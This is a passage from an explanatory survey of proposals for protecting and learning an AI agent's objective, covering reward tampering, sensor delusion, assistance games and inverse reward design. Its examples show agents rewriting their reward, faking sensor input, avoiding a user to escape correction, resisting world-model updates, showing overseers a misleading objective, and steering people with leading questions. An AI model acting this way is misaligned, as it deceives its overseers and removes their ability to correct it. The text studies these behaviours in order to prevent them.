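Many policies meet the same aspiration, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. It needs these criteria because an average can hide extreme results. For example, a plan that makes exactly 4 deliveries and a plan that makes either 0 or 8 with equal probability both have an expected total of 4. The safety criteria are heuristics, so the researchers guarantee only that the agent meets the aspiration. Unlike a quantilizer, the agent doesn't need a trusted distribution, but nothing limits how likely a harmful action can become.

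This proposal fits verifier schemes best. Dima and colleagues liken an aspiration to a safety specification, and a written world model could supply the states and probabilities that their algorithm requires. LeCun's planner could use aspirations at the higher levels of a plan, where a goal such as "reach the airport by six" already sets a target for the level below. Its learned latent states don't form a finite list, so engineers would have to adapt the algorithm and would probably lose the exact guarantee. In a brain-like system, programmers could reward the agent for staying within the set, but it might then seek ever greater certainty of doing so, as the satisficer did with its deliveries.

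## Which proposals for learning and protecting the objective could be applied again?

Impact penalties and quantilizers limit the harm that a wrong objective can do. Other proposals remove the agent's reasons to tamper with its objective or let it learn a better one from people. LeCun's planner already has much of the protection against tampering, because it scores every plan with its current cost. Learning the objective from people is harder to add, because LeCun wants that cost never to change. Verifier schemes keep the specification outside the agent, where people can guard and revise it. Brain-like systems would need extra mechanisms to protect the objective and are poorly suited to holding several possible objectives at once.

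### Two kinds of tampering

An agent can tamper with its reward function by changing the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains this program. It can also give the program false inputs. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first with a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets the player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. They illustrate the second with a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

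*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering with the reward would be the best strategy for a capable agent that pursues it, because the agent could then receive the maximum reward at every step forever.

### Scoring the future with today's objective

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. The agent evaluates every predicted future by the objective it has now, even if the objective would be different by then. Suppose the delivery robot can either make a delivery or rewrite its reward function:

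| Plan | Reward the robot would receive | Value under its present objective |
|---|---|---|
| Make the delivery | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 100 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the reward it will receive, Σₜ Rₜ(sₜ), rewrites its reward function instead of delivering the parcel. It makes the delivery if it evaluates outcomes by its current objective, maximising Σₜ R_now(sₜ), because that objective assigns no reward to an undelivered parcel, however much the rewritten function would give.

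LeCun's planner is designed to apply its present cost function to each predicted state, so planning to replace that function with one that always returns zero would not lower the predicted cost. But if a fault once made the intrinsic cost module return zeros, the critic could learn that such faults lead to low costs, and the planner might then choose actions that cause one. Engineers could prevent this by recomputing the stored costs with a protected copy of the module before training the critic.

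In a verifier scheme, the planner gains nothing by changing its own reward, because the verifier does not use that reward. The specification can also forbid plans that alter the specification, the world model or the verifier.

Brain-like systems need more help, because they judge plans by learned values, and a single experience of tampering can change those values. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, screen each experience before the agent learns from it. When a reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicted, their method goes through four steps:

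1. It makes two copies of the agent.
2. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
3. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's present reward model and critic, which it freezes for the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

In one test, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points when pressed, so the agent earns the most reward by pressing it repeatedly while the box moves down. Ordinary training produced this behaviour, but the screened agent rejected the experiences that led to it. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, screened agents finished about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

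The comparison has to extend more than one training step ahead. Comparing the policies before and after a single step was unreliable, because the policy changed only once the critic already gave the new behaviour a high value. Freezing the reward model and dropping the check worked in five of the seven tasks but failed where the reward model contained errors. The full method made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

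If the frozen evaluator is always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can lower the agent's true performance by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. But the evaluator must already favour the intended behaviour. In the box test, agents without tampering-free early training did no better than ordinary ones. Opryshko and colleagues point out that the method wouldn't help in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. If the agent already values boosts, collecting more passes the check.

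### When the sensors are wrong

A fixed objective doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its own sensor data. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. They argued that several kinds of agent, including reinforcement learners, would choose to use it.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent compute utility from its model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he judges that they are happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and a film about happy dogs wouldn't change that judgment.

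His utility for a history h of actions and observations is:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here q is the learned world model and z is a possible history of its internal states. Suppose a kitchen robot can either wipe the worktop, which leaves it clean with probability 0.9, or tape a photograph of a clean worktop over its camera, which leaves the real worktop clean with probability 0.2. If utility is 1 when the camera image shows a clean worktop and 0 otherwise, wiping has an expected utility of 0.9 and the photograph has 1, so the robot uses the photograph. If utility instead depends on whether the worktop is clean, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so the robot wipes it.

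Hibbard demonstrated the method on two simple examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The method also requires designers to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. For example, they might specify a person by name, address and photographs, and the agent would look for a matching structure in its learned model. If it finds none, the method fails, so the proposal depends on solving the problem of naming concepts in such a model.

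LeCun's cost module is already close to this proposal because it scores latent states. This helps only if the latent state represents a clean worktop differently from a photograph of one. Opryshko and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Their method prevented this only when they supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition.

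Everitt and colleagues give a reason to expect that a learned model could sometimes distinguish the worktop from what the camera shows without being designed to. If the photograph may later come off, keeping track of the worktop underneath would help the model predict future images. This would require training data that includes such events and predictions that reach far enough ahead. A written world model makes the distinction easier because designers can give the worktop and the camera separate variables, so Hibbard's proposal fits best in verifier schemes. In a brain-like system, a reward that depends on thoughts could serve a similar purpose if the assessors had learned the difference.

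Basing utility on the world model also gives the agent a reason to protect that model. Retraining the model can change which outcomes a fixed cost function favors. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that foresees this may resist updates to its world model, including updates that people want.

### The price of protection

An agent that judges by its current objective also has reason to keep people from correcting that objective. Everitt and colleagues show this in a gridworld where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

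| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Makes the function reward both objects, then collects both |
| Uses its current objective and foresees how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current objective and ignores that effect | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended objective | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds |

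Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between the two current-objective agents based on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. The agent that ignores the effect of a correction can waste effort, for example by carrying rocks to the goal and later having to remove them.

LeCun's planner appears to belong in the third row. It searches for a whole sequence of actions as if it will carry them all out, and doesn't account for a future planner with a different cost function. That would change if the world model learned to predict the agent's own behaviour after an update. The critic could also bring the problem back, because it learns from the outcomes that actually followed. In a brain-like system, the screening method could reject corrections as well as tampering, because both lead to behaviour that the present values score badly.

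Openness to correction also rests on the assumption, made by Everitt and colleagues, that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An objective module may break this assumption. If people can read the objective and use it to decide whether to trust the agent, the objective affects the world directly, and the agent might gain by showing them a more reassuring one. Engineers would have to make sure that the objective people inspect is the one the planner uses.

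### Treating the objective as unknown

The agent in the last row of the table has no finished objective to defend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which describes what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and learns from what the person does, so it has reason to watch, ask and accept corrections. The off-switch game is a small example.

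The evidence can include the objective that the designers wrote. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the robot assumes that designers chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. It then works out which true rewards would explain their choice:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The delivery robot's designers gave no value to the vase. Either they don't care about vases, or they would prefer a late delivery with an intact vase to an on-time delivery with a broken one. The robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5.

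Suppose the designers tested the robot in a building with vases, and the written reward made it break some. Designers who don't care would keep such a reward with probability 0.9, and designers who do care would keep it with probability 0.1. The probability that they don't care rises to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the test building had no vases, both kinds of designer would keep the reward with probability 0.9, so the robot would still assign probability 0.5 to each kind.

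The robot's route depends on the probability it assigns to vases not mattering. The short cut is worth 10 if vases don't matter and 4 if they do, while the corridor is worth 7.6 either way. At a probability of 0.9, the short cut is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the robot takes it. At 0.5, the short cut is worth 7, so the robot takes the corridor. The designers' silence about vases is evidence that vases don't matter only if the designers had a chance to notice the problem.

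The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* is more cautious than this calculation, because its plans avoid states where the possible rewards disagree strongly. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method reduced reward hacking in experiments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each test environment and treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. Engineers could write guardrails the same way, with one version for kitchens and another for warehouses, instead of looking for a formula that works everywhere.

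All these methods need a rule for how likely people are to say, do or write something, given what they want. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn this rule from experience alone, because it never observes the true objective. If designers get the rule wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

### An objective module that can learn

To hold such a distribution, an objective module would need several candidate objectives, a probability for each, and a rule for updating the probabilities from evidence. LeCun's cost is a natural starting point because it is a weighted sum of terms, so the candidates could share terms and differ only in the weights.

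The module must keep the whole distribution over the weights, not just the average. In the vase example, the penalty for a broken vase is either 0 or 20, so at even odds the average is 10. The short cut then scores 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7, as before. But a planner given only the average acts as if it were sure the penalty is 10, so it has no reason to ask.

Updating the probabilities conflicts with LeCun's rule that nothing may change the intrinsic cost. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, LeCun says the rule is meant to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Designers could respect that aim by freezing the candidate terms and the updating rule while letting the probabilities change. The configurator, which already sets the weights, could then take them from the current probabilities.

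However, the configurator shouldn't estimate the probabilities itself, because it learns to help the agent succeed and may favour objectives that are easy to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this danger from direct tampering. An agent could shift the evidence towards a utility function that it can satisfy more easily. For example, a robot might ask people leading questions until they seemed not to care about vases.

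Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to remove the incentive. In the first, the agent treats the person's answers only as evidence about a fixed fact. If it initially assigns that fact a probability of 50%, its expected probability after any question is still 50%, because a correct updating rule discounts answers that the question made likely. In the second, the agent uses the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a safe, fixed policy. LeCun's planner could use its world model to predict what would have happened under that policy. Neither method stops an agent from gathering information by harmful means, such as interrogating someone, so designers would still need to limit how it asks.

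A fixed list of terms can also leave something out. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn its objective while ignoring the possibility that people will change the learning process. The agent would then have no reason to resist if people replaced a faulty process, or stopped the learning and kept the current objective.

In a verifier scheme, people could revise the specification as they learn more. Between revisions, the verifier could keep several candidate specifications and approve only plans that satisfy every plausible one. A brain-like system has a single valence, so it has no obvious place to store a distribution over possible objectives. Programmers could reward it for asking questions, but it might come to value asking them more than learning the answers.

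### Attempts to scale assistance games

Solving assistance games exactly takes so much computation that early ones were tiny. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, but planning over every possible belief was still too slow to do while a robot was running. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the full game exactly for a class of problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. LeCun's planner could use this method for a simple choice that one gesture or answer would settle.

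Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated assistance game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In the long run, their algorithms let a person and an assistant earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The result assumes that the person follows an algorithm too, and that the assistant's behaviour doesn't influence what the person wants. A brain-like system could in principle play the assistant, which needs to observe only the person's actions, its own actions and the shared reward.

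*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach to a much larger game. Its assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a planner based on AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose actions.

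With a simulated person, the planning assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3%. Real players rated the planning assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the planning assistant often removed the other extra blocks.

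The best assistants were trained with a model of human behavior that combined planning with imitation of five real players. Simulated people who pursued the goal almost optimally built much faster than real players and were poor predictors of what those players did.

LeCun's design already has a planner and a world model, so it could easily accommodate this system. The system's goal predictions are also readable, because they form a map of likely blocks. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the trained assistant did just as well when they turned off its planner and let the policy choose actions directly. Without the planner, editing the predicted goal wouldn't change the assistant's actions.

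Language models let researchers write the candidate goals in English. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes several interpretations of a request, weights them, and simulates the answers to possible questions. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the utility lost by asking. For the delivery robot at even odds, acting at once has an expected utility of 7.6 and knowing the answer first has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.6 = 8.8, so it should ask if asking loses no more than 1.2. At 90%, knowing the answer adds only 0.36.

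On household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When the user could easily correct a finished answer, it often answered before asking anything. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions at higher levels of reasoning effort. The method would fit best in LeCun's planner, because comparing predicted results with and without the user's reply is the kind of calculation the planner already does.

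*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a small language model on conversations with simulated users who have hidden wishes, and rewards it for working out what they want. This approach would suit a brain-like system, but the system's habits of asking clarifying questions would be as hard to inspect as its other learned motives.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose list of goals can change during a conversation. For example, someone may ask for cake ingredients, then add that the cake must serve twelve and contain no dairy. The system compares possible sets of goals in pairs and keeps those that win most often. In grocery, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat assistants that had no explicit list, usually at a slightly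 higher cost.

A separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions shows that this approach is weak at generating candidates. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model directly succeeded in about 60% of cases. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only 33% of the time, no better than the simpler methods. A verifier scheme could host the list and have people check each goal before anyone adds it to the specification. They might notice a missing goal that the system would not have proposed.

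*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without the list. The assistant learns to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the person, without guessing the person's goal. A written cost term for reducing people's options would suit LeCun's planner. It would resemble attainable utility preservation, but would protect what people can achieve instead of limiting changes in what the agent can achieve.
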